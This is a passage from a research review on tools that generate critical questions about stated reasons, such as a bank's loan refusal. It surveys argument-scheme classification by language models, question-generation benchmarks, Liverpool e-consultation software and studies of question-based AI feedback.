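Choosing among fewer schemes is easier. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) gave seven language models 686 arguments from the debating website Kialo, covering seven schemes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.65. They also compared human and machine-written arguments on four schemes. The models were close to perfect on the machine-written ones, which follow the template closely, with premises stating outright that a named person is an expert in a named field. People write things like "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO", which the models often mistook for an argument from example or from consequences.

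Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* competition (2026) found the same gap. Teams had to sort arguments from Reddit by whether they recommend an action or support a judgement, and by whether they rely on the subject matter or on a source such as an expert. The organisers also provided a version of each text rewritten to make the scheme explicit. The best system scored 0.72 on the ordinary texts and 0.98 on the rewritten ones (Touché, 2026). The winning system on ordinary texts scored only 0.18 at detecting arguments that rely on a source, although the test set appears, from the recall figures, to have contained just five of them.

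| Study | Texts | Categories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues | Television debate | Over 20 schemes | 0.29 |
| Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues | Television debate | 8 families | 0.62 |
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | Online debate | 7 schemes | 0.65 |
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | Online debate | 4 schemes | 0.72 |
| Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues | Machine-written arguments | The same 4 schemes | 1.00 |
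| Touché | Reddit comments | 2 two-way choices | 0.72 |
| Touché | Reddit comments, rewritten | 2 two-way choices | 0.98 |

These scores probably understate how well the step works for the applicant. The labels "argument from a rule" and "argument from lack of knowledge" would both lead her to the error, but an F1 score would count one of them as a mistake. The expert-opinion label would help her less.

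The schemes that suit her case are also rare in debates. Of the 441 arguments from *Question Time*, three were arguments from an established rule and five were arguments from ignorance, also called arguments from lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on debates will have few examples of the patterns that a bank's refusals follow.

A single lender may be better off without the classifier. A bank refuses people for a limited number of reasons, so someone who knows lending could assign schemes to each reason once, and the program could look them up. An auditor who reads free-text decisions from many institutions would still need automatic classification. Heinrich, Al Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, split the task into a decision tree, which shows the steps where each scheme is hardest to classify, and an auditor could check those steps by hand.

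*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) points out that a system can recognise a scheme, for example by telling an appeal to authority from a slippery slope, without judging whether it has been used well. Judging that requires asking the scheme's critical questions, so a system that mislabels the scheme will ask the wrong ones. Such errors would affect *TRACE* (2026), which proposes auditing AI agents partly by the share of applicable critical questions answered in their reasoning, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), which scores models on their answers to these questions.

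### Templates and model-written questions

A program that has the argument's scheme can fill in the blanks in the standard questions for that scheme. Alternatively, it can ask a language model to write questions directly from the text. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) compared the two methods on 21 passages from American election debates and the BBC radio programme *Moral Maze*. For the first method, the templates were based on existing scheme labels and people filled in the blanks. This produced 129 questions, and people had to correct the wording of about 39% of them. For the second, two language models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote 495 questions about the same passages.

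The two methods were complementary. Template questions were most often about the link between premises and conclusion (27%), while valid model-written questions were most often about evidence (27%, against 24% of template questions). The methods differed much more on exceptions, which were the subject of 18% of template questions but only 3% of valid model-written ones. In addition, 16% of the valid model-written questions asked the speaker to define a term, which none of the templates did.

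The parental-leave applicant could use both kinds. A template would give her the exclusion question of whether another rule exempts her case. A model might generate a question about what the bank means by "interruptions in employment", and the answer could reveal that the bank counts parental leave as one.

Many of the model-written questions were no good, however. The study names three main failures, illustrated here with the loan letter:

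- *New topics* (10% of the 495 questions). The question brings in something the text does not mention, such as the bank's record on climate lending.
- *Views the speaker does not hold* (9%). An example would be asking why the bank thinks that parents make bad employees.
- *Questions that fit any argument* (13%). "What assumptions is the bank making?" is one.

Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt produced more of these generic questions. Zephyr wrote none without the definition, but a third of its output was generic with it. Overall, Calvo Figueras and Agerri counted only 137 questions, or 28%, as both relevant and valid. That figure is somewhat too low because they could check validity only for questions that matched an argument already labelled in the passage, which left 117 relevant questions unassessed.

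### Scoring the questions

The 2024 study was small and used models that were already modest for their time. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, followed it with 4,976 questions about 220 passages, adding Reddit discussions and public comments on regulations such as airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

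- *Useful* (61%): the answer could challenge an argument in the text.
- *Unhelpful* (23%): the question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- *Invalid* (16%): the question cannot challenge the text, because it has one of the three failures above, is unrelated to the text or is not critical of it.

The annotators agreed moderately on whether a question was useful (kappa = 0.54). Their agreement was higher than that of the *Question Time* annotators on which scheme an argument followed, although the two tasks are not strictly comparable.

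For the benchmark, 11 language models then each wrote three questions for every one of 34 test passages. Averaged over three automatic grading methods, the share of useful questions ranged from 42% for a small DeepSeek model to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are best read as a lower bound for current systems.

Automatic grading was also difficult. When language models were shown the guidelines and asked for a label, none had a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, which is barely better than chance. Comparing each new question with questions that people had already labelled worked better. One version represents the questions as vectors and finds the labelled question with the highest cosine similarity to the new one. If the similarity is above 0.65, the new question takes the same label, and otherwise it gets no label. In another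 version, Claude decides whether two questions ask for the same information.

With either version, about 35% of new questions initially had no match. Adding 1,326 labelled questions reduced that share and brought agreement with human labels to 0.48 for the vectors and 0.41 for Claude. By then each test passage had an average of 69 labelled questions. That much labelling is workable for a benchmark, but nobody will have done it for the applicant's letter, so a program could not use this method to check its questions before showing them to her.

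### Whether the schemes help

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which thirteen teams worked on the same data. Each system had to produce three questions per test passage and earned a third of a point for each useful one. The organisers graded the questions with the vector method and then labelled by hand the unmatched questions in each team's best run.

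Labelling the questions by hand changed which team won. A team from the research institute ELLIS Alicante scored 50.0 out of 100 on the automatic grading alone and 67.6 after the hand labelling, while the team that had led the automatic ranking rose only from 61.8 to 62.7. The better of the organisers' two baselines, a single prompt to a small model, scored 52.9.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which uses separate steps to write questions and choose among them. One model, the Questioner, writes eight candidates, four using the passage's schemes and four without them. A second, the Judge, selects three. GPT-4o played both roles in the winning run. A version with two small open models that could run on a laptop scored 36.3 on the automatic grading, compared with the winner's 50.0.

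Choosing among the candidate questions was the weak step. In tests with the small models, three candidates picked at random were useful 56% of the time, and the Judge's picks were useful 59% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 94%. The eight candidates nearly always included enough good questions, but the Judge could not reliably find them. That is a good reason to show a case worker all eight, since someone who knows lending could discard the bad ones in a minute or so.

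Evidence on whether the schemes help is mixed. With the small models, 57.7% of the system's questions were useful without schemes, 56.5% with them, and 62.4% when the Judge could choose from both sets. In that combined set-up, 81% of the chosen questions came from the prompt with schemes. But the same set-up averaged only 57.2% over three runs on a larger set of passages, so part of the gain may be chance. Among the other teams, two of the top four also reported that schemes helped. Two lower-ranked teams tried schemes and left them out, and one of these found that they made the questions rigid and formulaic. Several teams reported that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt.

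All these teams had data with human-assigned scheme labels, an advantage that a real program would lack. With labels from a classifier that scores 0.29, the schemes could easily do more harm than good.

### From debates to decision letters

The passages that most systems failed on in the competition resemble decision letters in some respects. One was a very short statement by Hillary Clinton about an unnamed trade agreement, and many systems made up the missing detail. In another, a *Moral Maze* speaker argued that the law protects borrowers over lenders. The argument was clear, but the systems often confused which side the speaker was on. The bank's letter is shorter than most of the test passages and is about lending, so both problems could arise.

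The benchmark's labels transfer badly from debates to decisions like the bank's. In a debate, it makes sense to reject questions that introduce new concepts, because they let a system change the subject. "Were any of these interruptions parental leave?" is probably the most useful question anyone could ask the applicant, but the bank's letter never mentions parental leave, so annotators who followed the benchmark's guidelines would have to consider marking the question invalid. They might also reject "Does any exception apply to you?" as too general, even though it introduces nothing new. Developers who tuned a system to this benchmark could end up training it to avoid the questions she needs.

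Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose to generate questions partly because a model can do it without outside knowledge, which lowers the risk of invented facts. That works when the weakness is visible in the text, but the weakness in the bank's argument depends on a fact about the applicant's life and a policy or law that makes the fact relevant. To suggest parental leave, a program would need an up-to-date list of recognised reasons for career breaks, which someone would have to maintain. The program would also have to address some questions to the applicant and others to the bank. This distinction is unnecessary in the benchmark because nobody answers its questions.

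The 2024 study lists more suitable training material, a collection of 545 legal arguments labelled for 12 schemes, although the researchers worked with debates instead. Legal arguments state their rules more explicitly than a refusal letter does, so they would help more with identifying schemes than with finding what a bank has left out.

The simplest remedy is to have the program work from the decision rules instead of the letter. If the bank supplied its three rules and identified the one that blocked the loan, the program would have little of the argument left to reconstruct. An expert could attach the schemes in advance, and the program would only have to fill in templates and add a few model-written questions about definitions. A bank that decides with a scoring model has no rules to supply. The program would have to build an argument from a list of influential features, and it would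 be guessing at the premise that connects "career breaks" to "high risk".

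## Tools that let people question stated reasons

The parental-leave applicant would not need a program to write questions for her if a tool showed her good ones that someone had already written. Researchers at the University of Liverpool built several such tools in the 2000s and early 2010s, before language models could draft questions. The tools were for citizens who disagreed with a government policy, so the reasons being questioned came from people rather than an AI system.

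One of the researchers, Trevor Bench-Capon, had answered letters from the public as a British civil servant in the late 1970s. In *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner sort such letters into requests for a justification, objections and counter-proposals. Officials can answer a request with a stock reply, but before answering an objection they have to work out what the writer objects to. Online petitions don't help with that. In *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, Cartwright and Atkinson discuss a petition, signed by 43,867 people, to repeal Britain's 2004 ban on hunting with dogs. The petition gave half a dozen reasons, including rural livelihoods and a prime minister's remarks on television, and a signature did not show which of them the person accepted.

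### Parmenides

The Liverpool tools all use a version of the practical-reasoning scheme, which justifies an action by what it will achieve. The fullest version has five parts:

- *Circumstances:* the situation is now R.
- *Action:* we should do A.
- *Consequences:* A will lead to a new situation, S.
- *Goal:* S achieves G.
- *Value:* achieving G promotes V.

Bench-Capon and colleagues give the example of someone who orders a lager in a pub on a hot day. The action gets them a drink (consequence), which slakes their thirst (goal) and makes them happier (value). A bank could defend refusing a loan in the same form: the applicant has career breaks, so refusing her avoids a risky loan (consequence), which keeps the bank's losses down (goal) and promotes its financial soundness (value). She can dispute any of these parts, or any of the links between them.

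In *PARMENIDES*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) counted 15 types of attack on such an argument, with 34 variants. Their first program offered users all of them, but casual users found picking the right move almost as hard as phrasing the objection in ordinary language. Parmenides, the web-based tool that followed, takes every user through the same pages so that they don't have to choose a move. It covers six of the 15 attacks.

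The example is the case for invading Iraq, as the debate stood before the war of 2003. Users read the government's argument and can click on its parts for a short justification. They can accept the argument, which ends the session, or challenge it on a series of pages:

1. Are the government's purposes, such as human rights, worth promoting?
2. Would the intended consequences promote them, and would the invasion have other consequences that undermine them?
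3. Would the invasion have the intended consequences, such as removing Iraq's weapons of mass destruction?
4. Could some other action achieve the same?
5. Are the current circumstances as the government describes them?

Someone who believes that Iraq has no such weapons can answer "not applicable" on the third page and deny the premise on the fifth. The government can then tell this person apart from one who thinks the weapons exist but that Iraq would disarm without an invasion, even though both might have signed the same petition.

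A user who rejects all the purposes on the first page goes straight to the exit, because Atkinson and colleagues see too little common ground for further debate. This is sensible for an opinion survey but would be a bad way to handle complaints, since the claim that a bank's rule serves an improper purpose is one of the more serious objections a person could raise.

After the questions, users can propose their own position by entering up to six relevant facts, an action, its consequences and the reasons these are desirable. A human moderator reads the entries and, if enough people mention the same fact, can add it to the list of circumstances that later users see. If the moderator doesn't believe the fact, its default on the list is "false". Parmenides never revises the government's proposal itself, so an objection changes the policy only if officials read the results and decide to act on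 them.

Cartwright and Atkinson later added software that analyses the answers and treats a premise as defeated if more users support its opposite. In their small example, eight users denied that repealing the hunting ban would create rural jobs and two agreed, so the argument from jobs failed. Counting users is a fair way to find out which part of a policy is unpopular, but not to establish facts about a case, such as whether a particular woman was on parental leave.

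### The Structured Consultation Tool

The Structured Consultation Tool (SCT) came out of IMPACT, a European research project that ran from 2010 to 2012. The tool built on Parmenides and gave more developed replies to people who disagreed.

By this time the researchers had a list of seventeen critical questions for the practical-reasoning scheme, in three groups:

- *Problem formulation* (eight questions). Which facts, actions and values are relevant? What do the actions lead to, and which values do they promote or harm?
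- *Epistemic reasoning* (two). What is the situation now, and will other people behave as expected?
- *Choice of action* (seven). Are there better ways to reach the goal, harmful side effects, or other values that the action gives up a chance to promote?

The groups of questions call for different kinds of answers. People who disagree about how to formulate the problem have different models of the world, and one of them has to change their model before they can continue. Evidence can settle an epistemic question, or the two sides can agree on an assumption. Disagreement over which action to choose may never go away, because people rank values differently.

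The parental-leave objection belongs mainly in the first group, because the applicant is arguing that the bank's description of the situation leaves out a relevant fact.

Bench-Capon and colleagues illustrate the SCT with a proposal to install speed cameras to reduce road deaths. A citizen who disagrees with the proposal sees five screens. The first has questions about the current situation, such as whether speeding is common. The second covers whether the stated goals promote the stated values, and the third covers whether cameras would have the predicted effects. The fourth lists alternatives, such as educating drivers, and gives the government's reason for rejecting any that the citizen selects. On the last screen, the citizen chooses which values matter and ranks them.

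Suppose a citizen doubts that cameras will make drivers slow down. When she answers "no" to that statement on the third screen, the tool opens a side path, which the researchers call a digression. The digression supports the prediction with an argument from a credible source, such as an expert or a survey. She can accept the argument and return to the main questions, or she can question the source. Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Towards a Structured Online Consultation Tool*, illustrate this with an invented Professor James, who asserts that the hunting ban has harmed rural livelihoods. An objector could reply that the professor has no qualification in rural economics. By answering yes-or-no questions, the objector has narrowed a general dislike of the policy to a single premise about the professor's expertise.

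In *Argumentation Based Tools for Policy-Making*, Wardeh, Wyner and colleagues describe a slightly different demonstration version, in which each statement came with the government's own answer already selected and a digression opened only when the user changed it. This keeps the survey short for people who agree, but it also makes agreement the easiest response. Someone who clicked through without reading would presumably count as a supporter.

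The SCT can answer only the objections that its builders expected. Its first screen has a box for other relevant facts, and in a lending version the applicant could type "the breaks were parental leave" there. The software would have no reply, so an analyst would have to read the comment, much as an analyst would have read a letter in the 1970s.

### How the software finds objections

The replies come from a formal model of the policy, called an action-based alternating transition system with values. The model contains the possible states of the world, the agents who can act, and their joint actions, each of which combines one action from every agent. The function τ gives the state that a joint action leads to, and the function δ gives whether a move between two states promotes a value (+), demotes it (−) or leaves it unchanged (=).

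An agent has an argument for playing its part in joint action *j* in state *q* if *j* leads to a state *q′* = τ(*q*, *j*), at least one proposition has different truth values in *q* and *q′*, and δ(*q*, *q′*, *v*) = + for some value *v*.

The speed-camera model has three propositions: road deaths are high, speeding is excessive, and there are unacceptable intrusions on privacy. At the start, the first two are true and the third is false. The agents are the government, motorists and "nature", which stands for whatever determines the uncertain effects. The model has four values, and it allows six joint actions from the starting state:

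| Government | What happens | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Nothing changes | – | – |
| Installs cameras | Motorists keep speeding and pay fines | Budget | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Motorists slow down and deaths fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Motorists slow down but deaths do not fall | Compliance | Freedom |
| Educates motorists | Motorists slow down and deaths fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
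| Educates motorists | Motorists keep speeding but deaths fall | Life | Budget |

Once the table exists, many critical questions become database searches. To find side effects, the software looks in the last column of the row a person has in mind. To find other ways of promoting the same value, it looks for that value in rows with a different government action. To find ways motorists might not behave as expected, it looks for rows in which the government does the same thing but the motorists do something else.

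### Questioning the citizen's own proposal

Users of early versions of the SCT said they wanted to make their own proposals. The Liverpool group responded with the Critique Tool, which uses the same kind of model with the roles reversed. The citizen proposes a policy, and the software questions it from the government's point of view.

Wyner, Wardeh and colleagues go through an example in *A Model-Based Critique Tool for Policy Deliberation*. The user first says which statements about the current situation are true. If her answers differ from the government's, the tool displays the government's view, and she can adopt it or keep her own. She then picks an action, says what it will lead to and names a value it will promote. The tool checks each answer against the model.

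In the example, she chooses to educate motorists in order to promote compliance with the law. The final screen lists the objections: education would exceed the budget, cameras would also promote compliance, and motorists might keep speeding even if fewer of them died, in which case her policy would not promote compliance. Another objection is that the government could have promoted the budget instead. According to the table, the only way to do that is to install cameras that fail to deter anyone, so that the fines keep coming in. The search correctly finds a row that promotes the budget, but few people would consider it a serious objection to educating drivers.

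The tool covers nine of the seventeen critical questions. Some of the eight it omits concern goals, which this version of the scheme does not separate from consequences. Others concern whether the model includes the right propositions, agents and actions. Wyner and colleagues omit these because they assume that the citizen and the government already agree on them.

That assumption would defeat the loan applicant's case. In a bank's version of the tool, she could say whether she had career breaks, but she could not raise parental leave if the model had no proposition about the reason for them. Bench-Capon and colleagues acknowledge that the government decides which circumstances count as relevant. They argue that a proposal must use terms the government accepts in order to persuade it, but when someone contests a decision, those terms are often the problem.

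The user also cannot argue with the tool's objections. She can only accept or ignore each one and follow links to supporting material. Wyner and colleagues say that the tool raises questions but does not resolve them. Doing so would require a separate kind of dialogue for each kind of disagreement. They note that disputes about causation had received little attention.

### A tool for all sides of a debate

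The Liverpool tools question one party's argument at a time. Thomas Gordon, who led the work on the Carneades model of burden of proof, built a polling tool that covers the arguments of every side. *Structured Consultation with Argument Graphs* (Gordon, 2013) describes how trained analysts first turn a policy paper and the public's comments on it into a graph of statements and arguments. The software then generates its questions by walking through the graph.

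A respondent first sees a claim and can agree, disagree or ask to see the arguments before answering. If she asks, the tool shows the arguments for and against, with quotations from the original documents, and she can accept or reject each premise. If a premise has its own arguments, she can examine those too. When she returns to the claim, she uses sliders to weigh only the arguments for which she has accepted every premise, because Gordon expected that weighing the others would confuse people. Then she gives her opinion again.

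Her answers can affect the formal result because the system can average everyone's weights and use the averages to work out which claims the arguments support. But this is still a poll, so one person with decisive evidence moves the average no more than anyone else does, and the agency can disregard the outcome.

At the end, the tool shows which organisations share the respondent's views. It calculates the percentage of claims on which she and a document take the same position, and it counts a claim as a match if neither has expressed an opinion on it. This produces odd results when many claims go unanswered. If a graph contains 100 claims and a short submission takes a position on ten of them, a respondent who skips every question matches it on the other 90, and the tool would report that the two have "very much in common".

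Gordon's design makes it easier to add argument schemes than the SCT does. Each scheme in the SCT has its own database table, and adding one means reprogramming much of the system. In Carneades, a lawyer or philosopher can write a new scheme in a specialised language without changing the polling software. Gordon's team had encoded about 20 of Walton's schemes. A tool for loan refusals would need some of these, such as the schemes for rules, expert opinion and practical reasoning.

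### Questioning a machine's advice

Federico Castagna and colleagues designed the Explanation-Question-Response (EQR) dialogue, in which a system explains a recommendation, the user asks about the explanation, and the system responds. Their chatbot, EQRbot, uses this dialogue to help patients understand why a system recommends a treatment. It answers from the arguments behind the recommendation, so patients can learn more about the reasons than they would from a single explanation. However, if a patient replies that the drug made her ill last time, the system can change its recommendation only by recording this as a new fact and working out its advice again.

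Some automated planning tools can answer a user's question by recalculating. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions, such as a delivery schedule, to reach a goal. Users often ask why the plan contains one action and not another. In an approach developed by Benjamin Krarup and colleagues, the software turns the question into a constraint that forces in the user's alternative, plans again, and compares the two plans. The user may find that her alternative takes longer, or that it is better and worth adopting. This answers her better than quoting the original reasoning would, because it tests her objection. It still relies on the planner's model of the problem, so a road closure that nobody entered would spoil both plans.

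The Dutch National Police use argumentation software to handle reports of suspected online fraud, such as when a buyer pays for goods that never arrive. The software asks most of the questions, applies rules about what counts as fraud to the person's answers, and stops when no further answer could change its conclusion, a condition known as stability. It then advises the person whether to file a report. The person's answers can therefore change the result directly, which none of the Liverpool tools allow. But the questions concern the facts of the case, so they are of little use to someone who disputes the rules.

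Stability would be a useful test for the bank too, because it would stop the bank from refusing someone while an unanswered question could still reverse the decision. But the guarantee covers only the questions the designers included.

### What the trials found

There is little published evidence on how well people can use the policy tools. Atkinson and colleagues said they were satisfied that the public could use Parmenides, but they gave no trial data. Two years later, Cartwright and Atkinson were preparing large field tests. The SCT's designers drew on evaluation studies of Parmenides in Cartwright's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Digital decision-making*. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention small evaluation exercises in which users liked the SCT's aims and found it easy to learn, but they do not say how many people took part. PEP-NET, a European network for online participation, advertised webinars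 where people could try the IMPACT tools and discuss improvements. Bench-Capon and colleagues still called the SCT and the Critique Tool research prototypes that needed a test on a live policy issue. Gordon reports no user trial of the Carneades polling tool.

The best figures come from a different kind of tool, the argument map, which shows a debate as a diagram, without critical questions. The WAVE platform let people explore and add to maps of the debate on climate policy between December 2009 and January 2011. Panopoulou, Dalakiouridou and colleagues (2012), in *Citizens’ Evaluation of an Online Argument Visualisation Platform for eParticipation*, collected 319 questionnaires, nearly all from Lithuania and France. Of the respondents, 59.6% found the platform fairly easy to use and 11.6% very easy. About a third (32.6%) said something had confused them. Some could not easily tell an issue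 from a position or an argument, and crowded maps were hard to read.

Of the respondents, 95.6% said that the platform helped them understand the issues, but the survey did not check what they had understood. The questionnaire was also on the platform, so it probably missed many people who had given up early. Even among those who answered, almost half had contributed once or never. Better-educated respondents found the platform easier, although the correlation was weak (0.20). If the same held for contesting decisions, the tool would be most helpful to people who already write the best letters.

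In *Evaluation of an Argument Visualisation Platform by Experts and Policy Makers*, Tambouris, Dalakiouridou and colleagues had five experts and seven policy makers evaluate the same platform. Three experts found it rather easy to use and two found it rather difficult. Two policy makers thought it too complex, while the other five found the basic functions easy. Five policy makers gave it four out of five for helping people understand complex legislation, and the other two gave it one. The sample is so small that these figures show little more than that opinions were divided.

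The confusion over issues, positions and arguments supports the Liverpool decision to ask plain questions and keep the theory hidden. Atkinson and colleagues had learned the same lesson from their first program. Many WAVE users also wanted to know whether their contributions had affected any decision. One of the experts doubted that citizens would take part unless someone promoted the platform strongly and tied it to their local circumstances. A person whose bank has refused her a loan needs less encouragement, so low participation in policy debates is weak evidence of whether she would use a tool to question the bank's reasons.

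All of these evaluations tested whether people liked a tool or could operate it. None measured how many users would find a mistake planted in an argument, which is closer to what later experiments on AI advice have measured.

### The cost of building the model

All of these tools need people to prepare the subject matter in advance. For the SCT and the Critique Tool, someone has to list the relevant facts, the possible actions, their effects and the values at stake. The work grows quickly, because *n* propositions give up to 2ⁿ states, and *k* agents with *m* possible actions each give up to *mᵏ* joint actions. The speed-camera model could have had eight states and twelve joint actions. Its builders cut these to seven states and six joint actions by ruling out combinations and by letting "education" stand for any effective measure that costs too much, including extra traffic police.

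Such shortcuts keep the model manageable, but each is a judgement that a citizen might dispute and will probably never see. It is also easy to make mistakes. In the paper by Bench-Capon and colleagues, the table treats privacy correctly, but the formal definition has its signs reversed, so that intruding on people's privacy counts as promoting it. The error is harmless in an academic example, but in a working system it could generate the wrong objections for everyone until somebody noticed.

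The other tools also require manual work, though of different kinds. Cartwright and Atkinson's Debate Creator lets an administrator set up a new Parmenides debate without programming, but the administrator still has to understand the scheme and fill in every part of the argument. Gordon expects analysts to need weeks of training before they can reconstruct arguments for Carneades. The Dutch police need rules specific to fraud, which would not help with burglary.

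Bench-Capon and colleagues reply that ordinary consultations also take a lot of time and expertise, and that better feedback would justify the effort. The effort seems easier to justify for a bank, which could use one model of its lending policy for thousands of refusals, whereas a government needs a new model for each debate. The bank could also add a question about parental leave after the first successful complaint, and every later applicant would benefit.

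Modelling a bank's arguments by hand works best when the bank decides by rules, because modellers would have to guess at a scoring model's reasons. Newer tools such as ArgLLM-App have a language model draft the arguments and let users inspect and correct them. That saves labour, but someone who knows the bank's policy still has to check that the arguments shown are the ones behind the decision.

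## Experiments on whether questions help people judge AI advice

Researchers who study AI advice have tested whether people notice a bad argument more often when they are asked a question about it. The results are encouraging for short logical puzzles. There is much less evidence on professional decisions, and most of it consists of opinions about prototypes.

### Explanations phrased as questions

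Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, showed 204 participants socially divisive statements and asked them to judge whether each was logically valid. They compared three conditions: no feedback, a causal explanation from an AI system, and feedback that turned the relevant information into a question. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 equality bill ended in repeal. The AI's question was whether the failure of one bill meant that other government actions would fail too.

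The questions helped participants recognise logically flawed statements significantly better than either the explanations or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, they also made people keener to check other sources before making up their minds. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives the example of a claim that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a game. Half of the participants who read the plain statement thought it logically correct, while 70% of those who got the question spotted the fallacy. This single example was chosen for a magazine article, so the average effect may well have been smaller.

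The AI in this experiment was always correct, so each question pointed to the flaw and the participant only had to answer it. A question about the bank's letter may not point to a flaw. Even the best system in the 2025 question-writing competition produced useful questions only about two-thirds of the time, and a poor question could do harm by drawing the applicant's attention to a sound part of the argument.

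The main result also covers only flawed statements, and people will catch more of those if they simply become more suspicious. Suppose that half the statements are flawed, and that questions raise the share of flaws people spot from 50% to 70%. If people also reject 50% of the sound statements instead of 30%, their overall accuracy stays at 60%. For a doctor deciding whether to follow advice, that would be no improvement. The loan applicant, however, loses the loan if she fails to suspect a wrong refusal, whereas wrongly suspecting a sound one only takes some of her time and a review by the bank. A question that only made her more suspicious might therefore still help her.

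The task tested logic but not the truth of the premises. The question in the equality item takes the repeal for granted, although Britain's Equality Act 2010 was still in force at the time of the experiment. Someone could answer the AI's question correctly without noticing the false premise. This matters for loans because wrong or incomplete records are among the strongest grounds for a challenge. A question modelled on this format, such as "If someone has had a career break, does it follow that they will default?", would help the applicant see that the inference is weak, but it would not prompt her to say why she was away.

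Results from other designs are less clear. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of supporting people who make decisions with AI help, measuring engagement against a first phase without AI. Engagement rose significantly when people entered their own thinking (p = 0.006) and when they saw a comparison of human and AI performance (p = 0.009). The result for AI-generated questions was borderline. These p-values don't establish that questions work worse than the other two designs, because a gap between p-values is not a test of the difference. Greater engagement also doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. The results suggest that adding a question to a screen has no dependable effect by itself.

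*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of fake news, found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at detecting it on their own. Guided questions correlated with higher accuracy on judgments people made before any AI help (r = 0.46), while giving the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy (r = −0.31). The researchers suggest that questioning may teach people to judge for themselves. But causation could just as easily run the other way, because people who are already good at spotting fake news may have conversations with more questions.

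### Reflection machines

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023), from Radboud University in the Netherlands, proposes a second program to accompany the decision-support software that professionals use. The first program recommends an option. The second questions the person about the pending decision and argues against whatever they are about to choose. The purpose is to stop people from approving recommendations without thinking.

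They illustrate the need with a 40-year-old man who has had back pain for over a year. A prediction tool puts his likely benefit from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persists until a physiotherapist suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirms it, and surgery relieves all his symptoms within three months. From the start, the pain had spread to his legs when he walked and he had tended to lean forward, but the tool's low figure led the surgeon to overlook these clues.

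A reflection machine would base its questions on the weakest evidence for the chosen option, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. The reason for the applicant's career breaks would count as missing evidence, although Haselager and colleagues have in mind tests that a doctor could have ordered.

The group's first proof of concept showed that software could produce plausible counter-questions with little medical knowledge, but it didn't test whether they helped anyone. A Radboud thesis, *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making*, then tested the idea with medical students, who used decision-support software with either counter-questions or questions unrelated to the case. The unrelated questions make a good control because any interruption gives a person time to think again. The counter-questions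 may have affected the students' final decisions, and the students seemed to prefer them and to have more control. These findings are tentative because the sample was small. Any effect on decisions could also be harmful, since a persuasive counter-question can lead someone to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Ten kinds of question

In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) tried to determine systematically what such a machine should ask. They combined a classification of Socratic questions, which teachers use to probe students' reasoning, with a bank of questions that users commonly have about AI systems, and arrived at ten things a decision-maker can reflect on. Their examples come from medicine and education. The table adapts the ten to a loan officer who is about to follow the scoring model and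 refuse the applicant.

| Subject of the question | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Case information | What were the breaks in her employment record? |
| Relevance of data | Do past breaks matter for someone who now has a job? |
| Dataset | Did the past loans include parents returning from leave? |
| Causal structure | Does a high risk of default follow from a career break? |
| Alternatives | Would a smaller loan be safe? |
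| Decision-maker's assumptions | What would you have decided without the score? |
| Stakeholder preferences | What does she need from the bank? |
| Consequences | What happens to her if the refusal is a mistake? |
| Change intervention | Could a feasible change in her circumstances lead to approval? |
| Model behaviour | How short would the breaks have to be for approval? |

The first row leads directly to parental leave, which none of the six questions for expert opinion does. Critical questions are based on the form of an argument, so they test the model's credentials or the rule's validity, whereas the taxonomy starts with the case file and focuses on what its entries mean. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a medical record that shows a patient has had back surgery but not when or on which part of the spine.

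Still, the loan officer cannot answer the first question without contacting the applicant, so it helps only if the bank lets the applicant reply before making a decision. None of the ten kinds of question covers whether a decision complies with the law or the institution's own policy. That omission makes sense for a doctor choosing a treatment, but a lender also needs the questions from the rule scheme.

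The evidence for the taxonomy is informal. An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher saw no obvious gaps in it, and three education researchers thought it relevant to teachers who use software to track pupils' progress. One of the medical experts pointed out that it is hard to generate a question about something the dataset leaves out. Fischer and colleagues reply that a general question could cover this, such as whether the decision-maker has considered a known factor missing from the data. They did not test whether the questions improve decisions, and leave that to later work.

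### What clinicians thought of the questions

The group then built a working version for back pain, described in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026). They copied the prediction tool that Dutch clinicians already use and added five questions. One question was whether age was relevant in this case, with a note that the patient was 47, close to a threshold of 50 in the software. Another was about the date and location of an earlier operation, because previous surgery lowers the predicted benefit of a new one.

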